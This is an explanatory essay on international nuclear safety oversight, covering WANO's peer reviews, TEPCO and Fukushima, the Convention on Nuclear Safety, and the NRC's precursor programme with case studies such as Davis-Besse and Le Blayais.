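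In October 1987 utility executives met in Paris and set up a committee to plan a worldwide association. The committee's chairman was Lord Marshall, a physicist who ran the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state power company for England and Wales. The charter the committee drafted in 1988 required each utility to provide information as well as receive it. On 15 May 1989, 144 companies signed it in Moscow. Marshall told the meeting it was sad that "we have needed accidents to persuade us", the Los Angeles Times reported that day in *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. The organisers also hoped to improve the industry's public image.

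WANO divided its members among regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a small office in London to coordinate them. Operators mostly joined the nearest centre. Moscow's members included plants in Ukraine, Lithuania, Bulgaria, Armenia, Hungary and what is now the Czech Republic. The Atlanta centre worked closely with INPO. This structure probably made it easier to recruit every operator, since no company had to answer to an office run by a Cold War rival. But it also meant that the four centres could apply the same standards differently.

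In its first years WANO concentrated on getting staff at Eastern and Western plants to talk to each other. It circulated reports of events, encouraged direct contact and visits between plants, and from 1990 collected figures on each plant's performance. It began peer reviews in February 1992, when the Paks plant in Hungary, which has Soviet-designed reactors, hosted the first of eight pilots. WANO completed its 200th review in 2003, and by February 2010 it had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once.

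### From invitation to follow-up

At first a plant had a review only if it invited one. WANO membership is still voluntary, but members must now host reviews. *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (Stricker, 2012), by WANO's then chairman, lists this obligation along with lending staff for reviews of other plants, reporting performance figures accurately and listening when other chief executives tell them to improve.

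Once WANO and the plant have agreed on a date, the regional centre assembles a team, mostly from other operators. The team typically spends two or three weeks at the plant, watching people work, inspecting equipment and questioning staff. It compares what it finds with WANO's *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which describes the industry's best practice. It also checks whether the plant has carried out the compulsory recommendations in WANO's reports on major events elsewhere. The company's chief executive is expected to attend the final meeting, where the team presents its conclusions. The plant then receives a confidential report on its strengths and the areas it should improve, and a smaller team returns later to see what it has done.

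WANO also reviews new reactors before their operators load the first fuel. Reviewers put the new crew through simulated accidents and examine how managers make safety decisions. Prozesky told EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) that WANO requires an operator to correct any shortcomings before loading fuel or starting the reactor. But WANO has no legal power to stop an operator that goes ahead without correcting them.

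### What WANO could not copy from INPO

WANO modelled many of these programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, but it could not copy the pressures that made American utilities take INPO seriously. The most important was a strong regulator, and only some of WANO's members faced one as demanding as the NRC. In Japan, TEPCO's preliminary simulations in 2008 suggested that it had badly underestimated the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that TEPCO did not report the simulations to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, and criticised the regulator for failing to review them.

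WANO also had no common insurer that could charge badly run plants more, because operators bought insurance in their own countries or relied on the state. No worldwide scheme made every reactor owner share the cost of an accident, as the American one does. WANO did not give plants an overall grade until after Fukushima, so before then it could not show a meeting of chief executives whose plant was the worst.

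Peer pressure was harder for WANO to apply. INPO dealt with a few dozen companies that shared a language and a regulator, while WANO's members came from more than 30 countries and many were state-owned. The head of a state-owned company may care more about a minister's opinion than a foreign utility's. WANO also reviewed plants less often. In 1991 INPO was visiting each American plant about every 17 months, but twenty years later WANO expected to review each plant only once in six years. World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation* reported that WANO's managing director, George Felgate, conceded after Fukushima that this was not enough.

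The quality of the work varied from region to region. Prozesky acknowledged in 2017 that after Fukushima some people in the industry had complained of inconsistent programmes. Reporting was uneven too. WANO depends on its members to tell it about equipment failures and mistakes, and it never received any reports about some reactors. A year without reports may mean that nothing went wrong, but the operator is more likely to have left events unreported. In 2013 WANO's chairman, Jacques Regaldo, said that these "silent units" no longer existed, but four years later Prozesky said WANO still occasionally found one.

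WANO's leaders knew about some of these weaknesses well before Fukushima. At WANO's 2003 general meeting in Berlin, a regional chairman listed eight recent severe incidents at members' sites. Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough* reports that the managing director, Sig Berg, then asked whether WANO had prevented any events or spotted plants in decline.

One of the eight was at Paks, the plant that had hosted the first pilot review. In April 2003 a badly designed system for cleaning fuel damaged the fuel inside it. Paks had relied too heavily on a well-known contractor, and nobody had independently supervised the contractor's work. The plant had a good reputation and its managers had been active, conscientious members of WANO, but taking part in peer review had evidently not been enough to make them question the contractor.

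Another difficulty was that WANO had no way to speed up a company's response to a review, even when the company had asked for it. In 2001 British Energy, which generated about a fifth of the United Kingdom's electricity, became the first company to invite WANO to review its head office as well as its plants. David Gilchrist, who ran its power stations, told the Berlin meeting that the reviewers had found room for improvement in "just about everything", including how clearly the company put nuclear safety first. British Energy accepted the findings, but when WANO returned two years later, progress was "unacceptably slow". The company was close to insolvency at the time, which may explain some of the delay.

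### WANO's reviews of TEPCO

Another speaker in Berlin was Tsunehisa Katsumata, the new president of TEPCO. The year before, the company had admitted that its staff had falsified safety records. Katsumata (2003), in *Reconstruction after Misconduct*, said that investigators had examined 29 cases of inspection and repair work and found serious misconduct in 16, including failures to report cracks inside reactors. During leak tests at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991 and 1992, workers had injected air into a containment to make it appear to leak less. TEPCO had to shut down 17 reactors for inspection.

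Katsumata said the engineers had feared long shutdowns if they reported faults, and had come to believe they could keep quiet as long as they themselves considered the plant safe. He described the nuclear division as a closed circle that resisted checks by the rest of the company, including management. To open it up, he had created an audit department that reported directly to the president. WANO's members therefore knew, eight years before the tsunami, that TEPCO's nuclear staff had hidden problems from their regulator.

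Before the accident, WANO reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice, TEPCO's other two nuclear plants three times in total, and the company's head office once. The findings remain confidential, but TEPCO summarised them in the reform plan it published in 2013. They mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation protection. TEPCO made improvements in response but admitted that its staff had not looked for the underlying causes. Because follow-up inspections interfered with normal work, employees seemed to concentrate on avoiding findings. When reviewers did find something, staff appeared to dispose of it neatly and move on. Katsumata's audit department had done no better because it checked whether people followed the manuals and did not examine the plant's design or its preparations for a severe accident.

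Reviewers would also have found little wrong with the plant's upkeep. INPO (2012) reported that both Fukushima plants had well-maintained equipment and orderly workspaces on the morning of the accident. The critical weaknesses were the height of the site and the position of the generators and switchgear, which WANO did not review. WANO had circulated experience from abroad, and Japanese operators knew that European plants had strengthened their flood defences after a flood at Le Blayais in France, but knowing this did not oblige TEPCO to act on its own flood risk.

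According to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, WANO said that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted to gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, to some extent, design. This defence is only partly convincing. WANO's reviews did not cover sea walls, so they could not be expected to identify a low one, but WANO's members had chosen what the reviews would cover. A review of how people run a plant should also detect a workforce that treats findings as a nuisance. Felgate (2012), in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a set of slides for a summer school in Oxford, included "Did WANO fail?" as a discussion question for students, and so seems to have thought the matter open.

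### The reforms after Fukushima

In April 2011 WANO appointed a commission of 14 senior industry figures, chaired by Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation. The Russian and Ukrainian operators each had a representative on it. WANO's members unanimously approved the commission's recommendations in Shenzhen that October, and WANO turned them into twelve projects. By 2015 it had closed ten and was carrying out the last two. The table shows the main reforms and draws largely on a WANO representative's account in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

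| Reform | What WANO reports having done | What it keeps confidential |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent reviews | Reviews each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two | Findings and follow-up results |
| Reviews of head offices | Had reviewed every member at least once by 2018, and now repeats this every six years | Findings |
| Overall assessment | Gives the chief executive a number that compares the plant with the rest of the industry | The number |
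| Severe accidents | Added emergency preparedness, severe-accident plans and fuel storage to its reviews | Findings |
| Design | Asks how a plant manages the design features its safety depends on, but does not evaluate the design | Findings |
| Checks on WANO itself | Gave London oversight of the regional centres, and assesses all its offices every four years | Results of the first assessment, in 2013 |

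WANO needed many more people to make these changes. It had 170 staff in 2011 and expected to have nearly 400 by 2014, the journalist Dalrymple reported after interviewing its leaders in 2013. The Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres all had to expand to carry out reviews more often.

Sanctions would have changed WANO more than any other reform, but it is hard to trace what became of them. Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*, reported after the Shenzhen vote that sanctions would apply to members that did not comply. They are not among the twelve changes that Felgate listed the following year, or in the 2018 account, and WANO has not publicly reported penalising any member. The new grade is a milder form of pressure, and in 2017 Prozesky still said he wanted chief executives to discuss their grades with each other. By then, INPO had been showing its members everyone's grades for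 decades.

WANO decided that its teams would take account of a plant's design basis but not recommend changes to it. Under the new system, a team visiting Fukushima could ask what TEPCO would do if a wave flooded the generators. It might find that TEPCO had no good answer, but it could not tell the company to build a higher wall. The reforms support little more than Prozesky's modest claim that WANO would now have "a better chance" of picking up such problems.

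Nearly all the evidence that WANO has carried out the reforms comes from WANO itself. In 2012 its president, Vladimir Asmolov, proposed publishing the reviews. Regaldo rejected the idea, arguing, as INPO had, that people would be less candid. He also declined to release the results of WANO's first review of its own offices, although that review contained no confidential comments from plant workers about their supervisors.

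Prozesky later gave another reason for keeping WANO's reports secret. They measure how far a plant falls short of excellence, he said, while national regulators make sure it meets the minimum standard, so the public doesn't need the reports to know whether a plant is acceptable. Relying on the regulator works where it is competent and independent, but it would have given little protection to people living near Fukushima, whose regulator had not reviewed TEPCO's tsunami simulations.

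### What governments agreed

Governments had been even slower than the utilities to let outsiders judge their plants. In 1960 the IAEA gave itself the right to send safety inspectors to certain projects it assisted. In 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in its rules with "safety missions", and Washington found that by 1997 it had never carried out an uninvited safety inspection. Its inspectors did check that countries were not diverting nuclear material to weapons, because most states had accepted a treaty requiring this, but governments regarded the risk of an accident as a domestic matter.

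Chernobyl weakened that view, since the fallout crossed many borders and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet government announced the accident. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed on two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radioactive material across a border, and the other sets out how a country can ask for help. Experts had prepared guidelines on both subjects by early 1985, but governments would not accept binding rules then. Fifty-one countries signed the conventions within hours of their approval in September 1986.

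Both apply only once an accident has happened. To help prevent accidents, the IAEA offered its own reviews, in which an international team examines how a plant operates. It began these reviews in 1982, and demand grew quickly after Chernobyl. The IAEA carried out 13 in the four years to 1986, then ten in 1987 alone. But a country had to request a review, and the IAEA had never reviewed Fukushima Daiichi before 2011.

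Governments did not adopt a treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. Washington describes several reasons for their reluctance. Some governments thought that only they could weigh the risks of nuclear power against their need for electricity. Critics feared that countries would agree only on the lowest common standard, which might undermine stricter national rules. Reactors also differed so much in design and age that some old plants might be unable to meet a uniform standard.

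The convention therefore sets out general duties, such as having a regulator with enough staff and authority, and uses peer review to encourage countries to fulfil them. Every three years or so, each government writes a report on how it meets its obligations. The others read it and send written questions, and they all discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. Some of this is public, unlike WANO's reviews. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, for example, has published other countries' questions and its own replies in *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) Questions and Answers for Canada*. INPO helped the NRC write *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for the April 2026 meeting.

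A country that neglects its duties under the Convention on Nuclear Safety faces awkward questions but no penalty. For example, Article 8 requires "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear power. Japan joined the convention in the 1990s, yet its regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the tsunami struck. Other governments could read about this arrangement in Japan's reports for more than a decade, but they could not make Japan change it.

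Governments accepted little more outside review after Fukushima. The IAEA drew up an action plan that encouraged them to invite regular reviews. The nuclear policy researcher Trevor Findlay, whose findings Carleton University (2012) summarised, thought governments were as reluctant as ever to give up sovereignty. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require safety upgrades at existing plants as well as new ones. The United States and several other countries objected, and in February 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims.

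### The war in Ukraine

WANO's founders had brought Soviet and Western operators together, and for three decades the Russian and Ukrainian companies worked together in its Moscow Centre. Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, was already moving from the Moscow Centre to the Paris Centre before Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. In 2017 the two centres carried out their first joint review at Energoatom's Rovno plant. In October 2019 Energoatom arranged for the Paris Centre to handle all its reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

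On 4 March 2022 Russian forces attacked and seized Energoatom's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe. World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine* describes it as the first operating civil nuclear plant to come under armed attack. On 31 March WANO's board transferred Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris Centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). In June Ukraine's regulator ended its safety agreements with Russia. The closed Chernobyl plant, which Russian troops had occupied for five weeks, moved to the Paris Centre in July. In Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), the plant's managers complained that the Moscow Centre had issued no statement condemning Russia's actions.

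WANO's regional structure allowed Ukraine's plants to leave the Moscow Centre without leaving WANO. But its system of voluntary reviews wasn't set up to handle one member taking over another's plant. Russia's state operator, Rosenergoatom, set up a subsidiary to run Zaporizhzhia and appointed its director, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*. European regulators regard the seizure as illegal. A peer review starts with an invitation from the company responsible for the plant, but two companies claim responsibility for Zaporizhzhia. The IAEA, which needs the consent of governments rather than operators, has had staff stationed at all of Ukraine's nuclear plants, including Zaporizhzhia, since January 2023.

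## Using near misses in place of missing accidents

Major accidents are rare, but their precursors are fairly common. Engineers use "precursor" for an event that does no serious harm but could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. Examples include a relief valve that sticks open until an operator notices, and a standby generator that would not have started, even if nobody needed it that month. Regulators can use a single precursor to identify a particular fault, and a large collection of them to estimate how close their plants have been coming to disaster.

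All three major accidents had precursors, and in each case somebody understood at least part of the warning well in advance.

### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse, 1977

The reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio is very similar to the one that melted at Three Mile Island, and Babcock & Wilcox made both. On 24 September 1977 it lost feedwater, and its relief valve opened and stuck. The pressure fell while the water level in the pressuriser rose, so the operators concluded that they had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. The crew at Three Mile Island made the same mistake eighteen months later. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent of full power, which left little decay heat to remove, and after about 20 minutes an operator realised that the relief valve was open, then closed a backup valve.

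Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. He proposed a rule for when operators could safely shut off the pumps. The department that sent instructions to customers worried that the rule might make operators overfill the system, so it referred the question to another department, which left it unanswered for months. Nobody rejected Dunn's advice, but the utilities had still not received it when the Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979.

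The NRC also failed to act after one of its staff pointed out the same problem in January 1978. James Creswell, an inspector who had looked into Davis-Besse, could not interest his superiors and finally took his concerns to two NRC commissioners six days before the accident. The Kemeny Commission pieced this history together. According to Blandford and May, it also noted that relief valves of this kind had failed eleven times before and that plants had not shared the experience.

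The event had done no damage, so it was easy to record as a valve failure that the plant had since repaired. The dangerous part was that the operators had misread the water level, which could happen at any reactor of the same design. No department at Babcock & Wilcox or the NRC had the job of following up on that error.

### Leningrad, 1975, and Ignalina, 1983

On 30 November 1975, operators at Leningrad were bringing the first large RBMK reactor back to power when the reaction surged in one part of the core and burst a fuel channel. A Soviet commission investigated and recommended weakening the effect of steam on the reactor's power and adding a faster shutdown system. Little of this had been done when Chernobyl exploded in 1986. The secretive ministry that made nuclear weapons also ran Leningrad, while the energy ministry ran Chernobyl, and operators at other plants learned little about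 the Leningrad accident.

Eight years later, physicists testing a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania found the flaw in the control rods when they measured a brief rise in the reaction as rods entered the core from the top. The chief designer warned the other plants, but this had little effect because nobody expected a crew to withdraw so many rods at once. The IAEA's advisory group, quoted by Blandford and May, concluded that people had "essentially ignored" both warnings.

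The incident at Leningrad had mainly shown the danger of steam, and the one at Ignalina the danger of the control rods. Both dangers were necessary for the Chernobyl explosion. An engineer who read the two reports together might have seen how they could combine, but secrecy made that unlikely. Neither report described a disaster, so neither would have prompted anyone to look for the other.

### Le Blayais, 1999, and TEPCO's estimate of 2008

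The Le Blayais plant stands on the Gironde estuary in south-western France. In 1999 its sea walls were between 4.75 and 5.2 metres high. The plant's annual safety report that November included a plan to raise them to 5.7 metres, but the owner, EDF, delayed the work. On the night of 27 December a high tide and winds of up to 200 kilometres an hour drove waves over the walls. The plant lost most of its outside power. At Unit 1 the water knocked out one of the two pairs of pumps that carry heat away from essential equipment, and at Units 1 and 2 it disabled part of the emergency cooling. Diesel generators and the remaining pumps kept the fuel cool.

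In response to this warning, EDF reviewed for seven years how bad conditions could combine. It also spent about 110 million euros on higher walls, better seals and other protection at its vulnerable plants. But Blandford and May could not tell what other countries had learned. The most useful lesson for Fukushima Daiichi was to keep water away from the backup power supplies, but Japanese operators were free to ignore it.

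TEPCO also had its own warning. In 2002 a Japanese government panel said that a great tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the Pacific coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where historians knew of none. When TEPCO's engineers applied this to Fukushima Daiichi in 2008, they calculated that the tsunami would reach 15.7 metres above sea level, more than 5 metres above the ground around the main buildings. In June they presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, and discussed building a sea wall. In July Muto decided to ask a committee of civil engineers to study the method first. The study was still under way when the tsunami arrived, and TEPCO had only just told the regulator about the estimate.

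Money was one obstacle, since a wall would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Another may have been the fear of making the plant look unsafe. TEPCO's managers avoided visible improvements for that reason, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of NRC historian Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk.

Muto argued in his defence that the 2002 forecast was speculative, and the panel had rated its own confidence as fairly low. Japanese judges have disagreed about how much weight the forecast deserved. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Muto and three other former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen for failing to act. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in 2025, and that year the Supreme Court let a criminal acquittal stand. It is less surprising that a manager chose to wait in 2008 when judges cannot agree on whether the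 estimate called for action, even after the disaster it described.

*Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017), an article for insurance actuaries, uses the example of a tsunami that swept all three main prefectures of north-east Japan in 869. An influential seismologist had put the largest possible earthquake in the region at about magnitude 8.2, but the 2011 earthquake reached 9. Woo argues that anyone who had asked how much worse the 869 earthquake might have been would have doubted that limit. He recommends asking, for every past event, what small change would have made it a disaster and how likely that change was.

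Each of these warnings failed to pass between two departments, two ministries, a company and its regulator, or two countries. They are easy to pick out in hindsight, but an organisation that receives thousands of reports a year needs a way to find the few that matter before an accident happens.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

In September 1978, a committee that had reviewed the NRC's first large risk study recommended analysing precursors as they occurred. The NRC had not yet started doing so when the meltdown at Three Mile Island happened six months later. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979.

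Analysts start with licensee event reports, which a plant must send the NRC when, for example, a safety system fails or the plant breaks the conditions of its licence. They discard reports of events that clearly had little bearing on core damage. For each remaining event, they use a computer model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. They set the probability of each failure that actually happened to 1. Equipment that worked keeps its normal probability of failing, because it might not have worked. They then multiply the probabilities along each remaining path to core damage and add the results.

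The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that a given precursor would have ended in core damage:

CCDP = Σ (product of the probabilities of the further failures on each path)

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid while one of its two diesel generators is broken. The plant also has a pump that runs on the reactor's steam and needs only batteries for its controls. The figures below are invented but realistic in size.

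| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The other generator fails, the steam-driven pump works, but nobody restores power before the batteries run down | 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.02 | 0.00076 |
| The other generator and the steam-driven pump both fail, and nobody restores power within an hour | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.00060 |
| Total | | 0.00136 |

The event had about a 1 in 700 chance of ending in core damage. If both generators had been working, each path to core damage would have required one more failure, with a probability of 0.04, and the total probability would have been about 0.00005. The broken generator made the loss of the grid 25 times more likely to lead to core damage.

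More often, plant staff find a broken generator while the grid is still working. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If this plant has a 0.03 probability of losing the grid each year and the generator was broken for 94 days, the chance of losing the grid in that time was 0.0077. The chance of core damage after a grid loss is 0.00136 with the generator broken and 0.00005 with it working. Multiplying the difference by 0.0077 gives an increase of about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. After a real generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the calculated increase was the same for one of its two reactors and half as much for the other.

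The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page sets out thresholds that apply to both kinds of result. A fault counts as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) to the probability of core damage. An "important" precursor reaches 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and a "significant" one, which the NRC must report to Congress, reaches 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). When an event has disturbed the plant, such as a loss of grid power, the lowest threshold can be higher, because the NRC compares the event with a standard loss of cooling at the same plant. This keeps routine shutdowns off the list. It also excluded a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in March 2024, which scored 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million.

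A score's accuracy depends on the model used to calculate it. In the worked example, the two generators probably came from the same factory, and the same technicians maintain them. If whatever broke one generator raised the other's chance of failing from 4 to 20 per cent, the first score would be five times higher. Some events can't be modelled well enough to score. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that in 1990 analysts scored 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information.

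### The first count and the argument over it

The programme's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka started with about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which they ranked 52 as significant. Human error played a part in about 38 per cent of the significant ones. They found no sign that older plants, or plants from any particular manufacturer, had more of them.

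An analyst who scores precursors can count each one as a fraction of an accident. Ten events that each had a 1 in 10 chance of core damage amount, on average, to one accident. On this basis, Minarick and Kukielka estimated that there would be 1.7 to 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. With the roughly 70 reactors then running in the United States, that meant an accident every three to eight years.

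Three events contributed most of the total. Three Mile Island itself accounted for about half. Another was a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where workers checking for air leaks with a candle ignited foam insulation and burned the cables that controlled the emergency cooling. The third was at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, when someone changing a light bulb in the control room dropped it and shorted out the power to many of the instruments.

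The estimate was far higher than those of earlier risk studies, and the NRC later described the report as controversial for that reason. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, INPO published a review in September 1982 with a much lower estimate. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) examined the study again the following February in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. They worked for Science Applications, which also employed Minarick and Kukielka, so the review was less independent than its title suggests.

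Estimates differ in large part because some analysts trust people to improvise more than others do. At Browns Ferry, the operators lost the normal emergency systems but used a small pump meant for another purpose to keep the core covered with water. One analyst may treat that as a narrow escape, and another as evidence that a competent crew will usually find a workaround.

In the study's preface, William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge where Minarick and Kukielka worked, wrote that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. He asked whether anyone could really say if an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected every four years or every hundred. Using precursors gave the analysts 169 events to study instead of one, but Three Mile Island still accounted for half of the estimate.

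The programme's estimate for 1980 and 1981 fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. About as many precursors occurred each year as before, but they were less serious, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems and extra protection. Some of the fall may have been luck, since two years without a fire like the one at Browns Ferry would not have been unusual in the 1970s either.

### What the programme finds now

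The NRC (1998) reported that 1997 was the first year without an important precursor, after about five a year over the previous decade. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists two important precursors from 2015 to 2024. There were 74 precursors of all kinds in those years, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The NRC's report to Congress for the 2025 fiscal year listed no event at a commercial power plant serious enough to count as an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

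These figures are encouraging, but the NRC has changed its reporting rules, screening and models several times, so they are not one continuous measurement. The plants sent in about 7,500 reports for 1980 and 1981, and 165 in 2024. Sattison warned in 2004 that so many changes made it inappropriate to read an overall trend from the programme's reports.

Even within the last decade, a trend would be hard to see. Hunter finds no statistically significant rise in precursors and takes this as a sign that the NRC's oversight and the operators' own efforts are working. But there are only about seven precursors a year, so their number could rise by half over a decade and still be hard to distinguish from chance. The two important precursors also account for about 65 per cent of the decade's total risk. Both were losses of grid power. The larger scored about 8 in 10,000 and followed a violent windstorm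 that struck the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in August 2020. One more storm like it would change the record substantially, so the regulator still has to judge safety largely from one or two events.

The programme is better at identifying weak points. Of the ten precursors in 2024, six involved diesel generators or the equipment that keeps them running. Hunter counts 16 generator precursors in three years, which equals the record set in 1990–1992. The NRC learned this without a station blackout, and operators can respond by reviewing how they maintain their generators. Another of the ten involved a faulty pressuriser relief valve at South Texas, the same kind of component that stuck at Three Mile Island.

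### The hole at Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse had another near miss in June 1985, when it lost feedwater again, the relief valve stuck open again, and about a dozen pieces of equipment malfunctioned. Astral Codex Ten retells how two operators ran down to locked rooms in the basement to restart the pumps by hand. The precursor programme put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 100, the highest for any event between 1984 and 1997. But the plant's best-known near miss developed over several years without anyone reporting it.

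The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. Control rods enter through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the lid of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse, some of the nozzles cracked and leaked. The water evaporated and left behind concentrated acid, which ate into the steel. When workers inspected the lid after the plant shut down in February 2002, they found a hole about the size of a football. At its deepest, the hole went through the full thickness of the steel, about 6 inches, and left only a stainless-steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick, which the designers had never meant to hold back the pressure.

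If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the vessel and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency pumps. The jet might also have damaged nearby control rods. The NRC later calculated that the damage to the lid and other faults at the plant had together added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over the preceding year. This was six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The programme recorded no other significant precursor from then until the end of 2024.

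There had been plenty of signs. Air filters inside the containment clogged with rust so quickly that staff sometimes had to change them every day or two. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, workers photographed reddish streaks running down the lid. The company, FirstEnergy, cleaned up what it could reach and restarted the reactor. Blandford and May think FirstEnergy probably put production ahead of safety.

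In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors about their nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling shutdown, in the spring. It assured the NRC that earlier inspections had found nothing alarming, without making clear that crusts of acid had hidden much of the lid. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. They calculated that the delay would add little risk, but they were assessing cracks in the nozzles, because nobody at the agency knew about the hole.

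Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor in 2006 with deceiving the NRC. Juries convicted the employees and acquitted the contractor. FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle the criminal case, and the plant was shut down for two years.

Concealment is only part of the explanation. NRC inspectors stationed at the plant could have followed up the clogged filters, and the agency's inspector general found that it had agreed to the delay partly to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. INPO's visiting teams also missed the problem. French operators had found cracks in similar nozzles about a decade earlier and begun replacing lids. The NRC's task force reported that many people in the agency and the American industry did not know of such experience abroad or had wrongly decided that it did not apply to their reactors.

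The episode also casts doubt on the good results of the late 1990s. Acid was probably already leaking on to the lid in 1997, the first year the NRC found no important precursor. The programme can score only what somebody has noticed and reported. Sattison argues that plants comply almost completely with the reporting law, because the NRC has inspectors at each plant and the penalties are severe. That is probably true of visible events, such as a shutdown or a failed pump, but the argument is much less reassuring about slow damage that staff have a reason not to examine too closely.

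Reporting depends on workers being willing to speak up. *Fall, fuel rod mishap and failed exams plague US nuclear revival effort* (2026), a Financial Times article copied by the campaign site nuclear-news, describes a warning the NRC issued in October 2026 to Holtec, which is trying to reopen the Palisades plant in Michigan. A contractor had fallen into the reactor cavity, and a bundle of fuel rods had nearly tipped over. The NRC told Holtec to deal with a "chilled work environment", its term for a workplace where people are afraid to raise safety concerns.

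The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists complaints the agency has received from workers at each site. Palisades had 8 in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026, the most of any plant that year. A high number is ambiguous, because workers who trust their managers have less need to go to the regulator. At Palisades, the high number fits the NRC's warning. At another plant, an absence of complaints could mean either that nothing is wrong or that workers are afraid to report problems.

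The number of reports also depends on the NRC. Its inspectors' findings brought about half of the past decade's precursors to light. If the agency inspects less or narrows what plants must report, as its September 2026 proposals might do, the number of recorded precursors could fall without any plant becoming safer.

### Plants that survived

Blandford and May point out that people looking for lessons tend to concentrate on failures and overlook what worked. When a blackout hit the north-eastern United States in August 2003, eight nuclear plants lost outside power, one of them for six and a half hours. All their emergency generators worked. Successes like this are needed to calculate a failure rate, which depends on how often generators started as well as how often they failed.

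The 2011 earthquake in Japan allows a better comparison than most because it hit several plants on the same afternoon. Onagawa stood on higher ground than Fukushima Daiichi because of a decision made in the late 1960s. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres, but Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who knew the coast's history, pressed for a much higher site, and the company built at 14.8 metres above sea level. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to reach firmer ground and make it cheaper to pump seawater.

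In 2007 the prefecture around the Tokai nuclear plant, north of Tokyo, published a new tsunami estimate, and the plant's owner responded by raising the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there, higher than the old wall. Water still got in through an unfinished section and disabled one of the three diesel generators, but the other two supplied enough power to cool the reactor.

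Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant on the same coast, had no such protection. The tsunami knocked out the pumps that carried heat to the sea at three of its four reactors. But one power line from the grid survived, so the operators still had lights and instruments and could put water into the cores. About 200 workers laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day to power replacement pump motors, and all four reactors had cooled to a safe temperature by 15 March.

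Four plants are too few to support a general theory, but differences between companies do not explain everything, because TEPCO ran both Daiichi, which melted down, and Daini, which did not. The plants also differed in how much spare height their builders had allowed and whether they still had some electricity. Daini's skilled crew made good use of the electricity they had. The staff at Daiichi were also resourceful, but they had no power and few working instruments.

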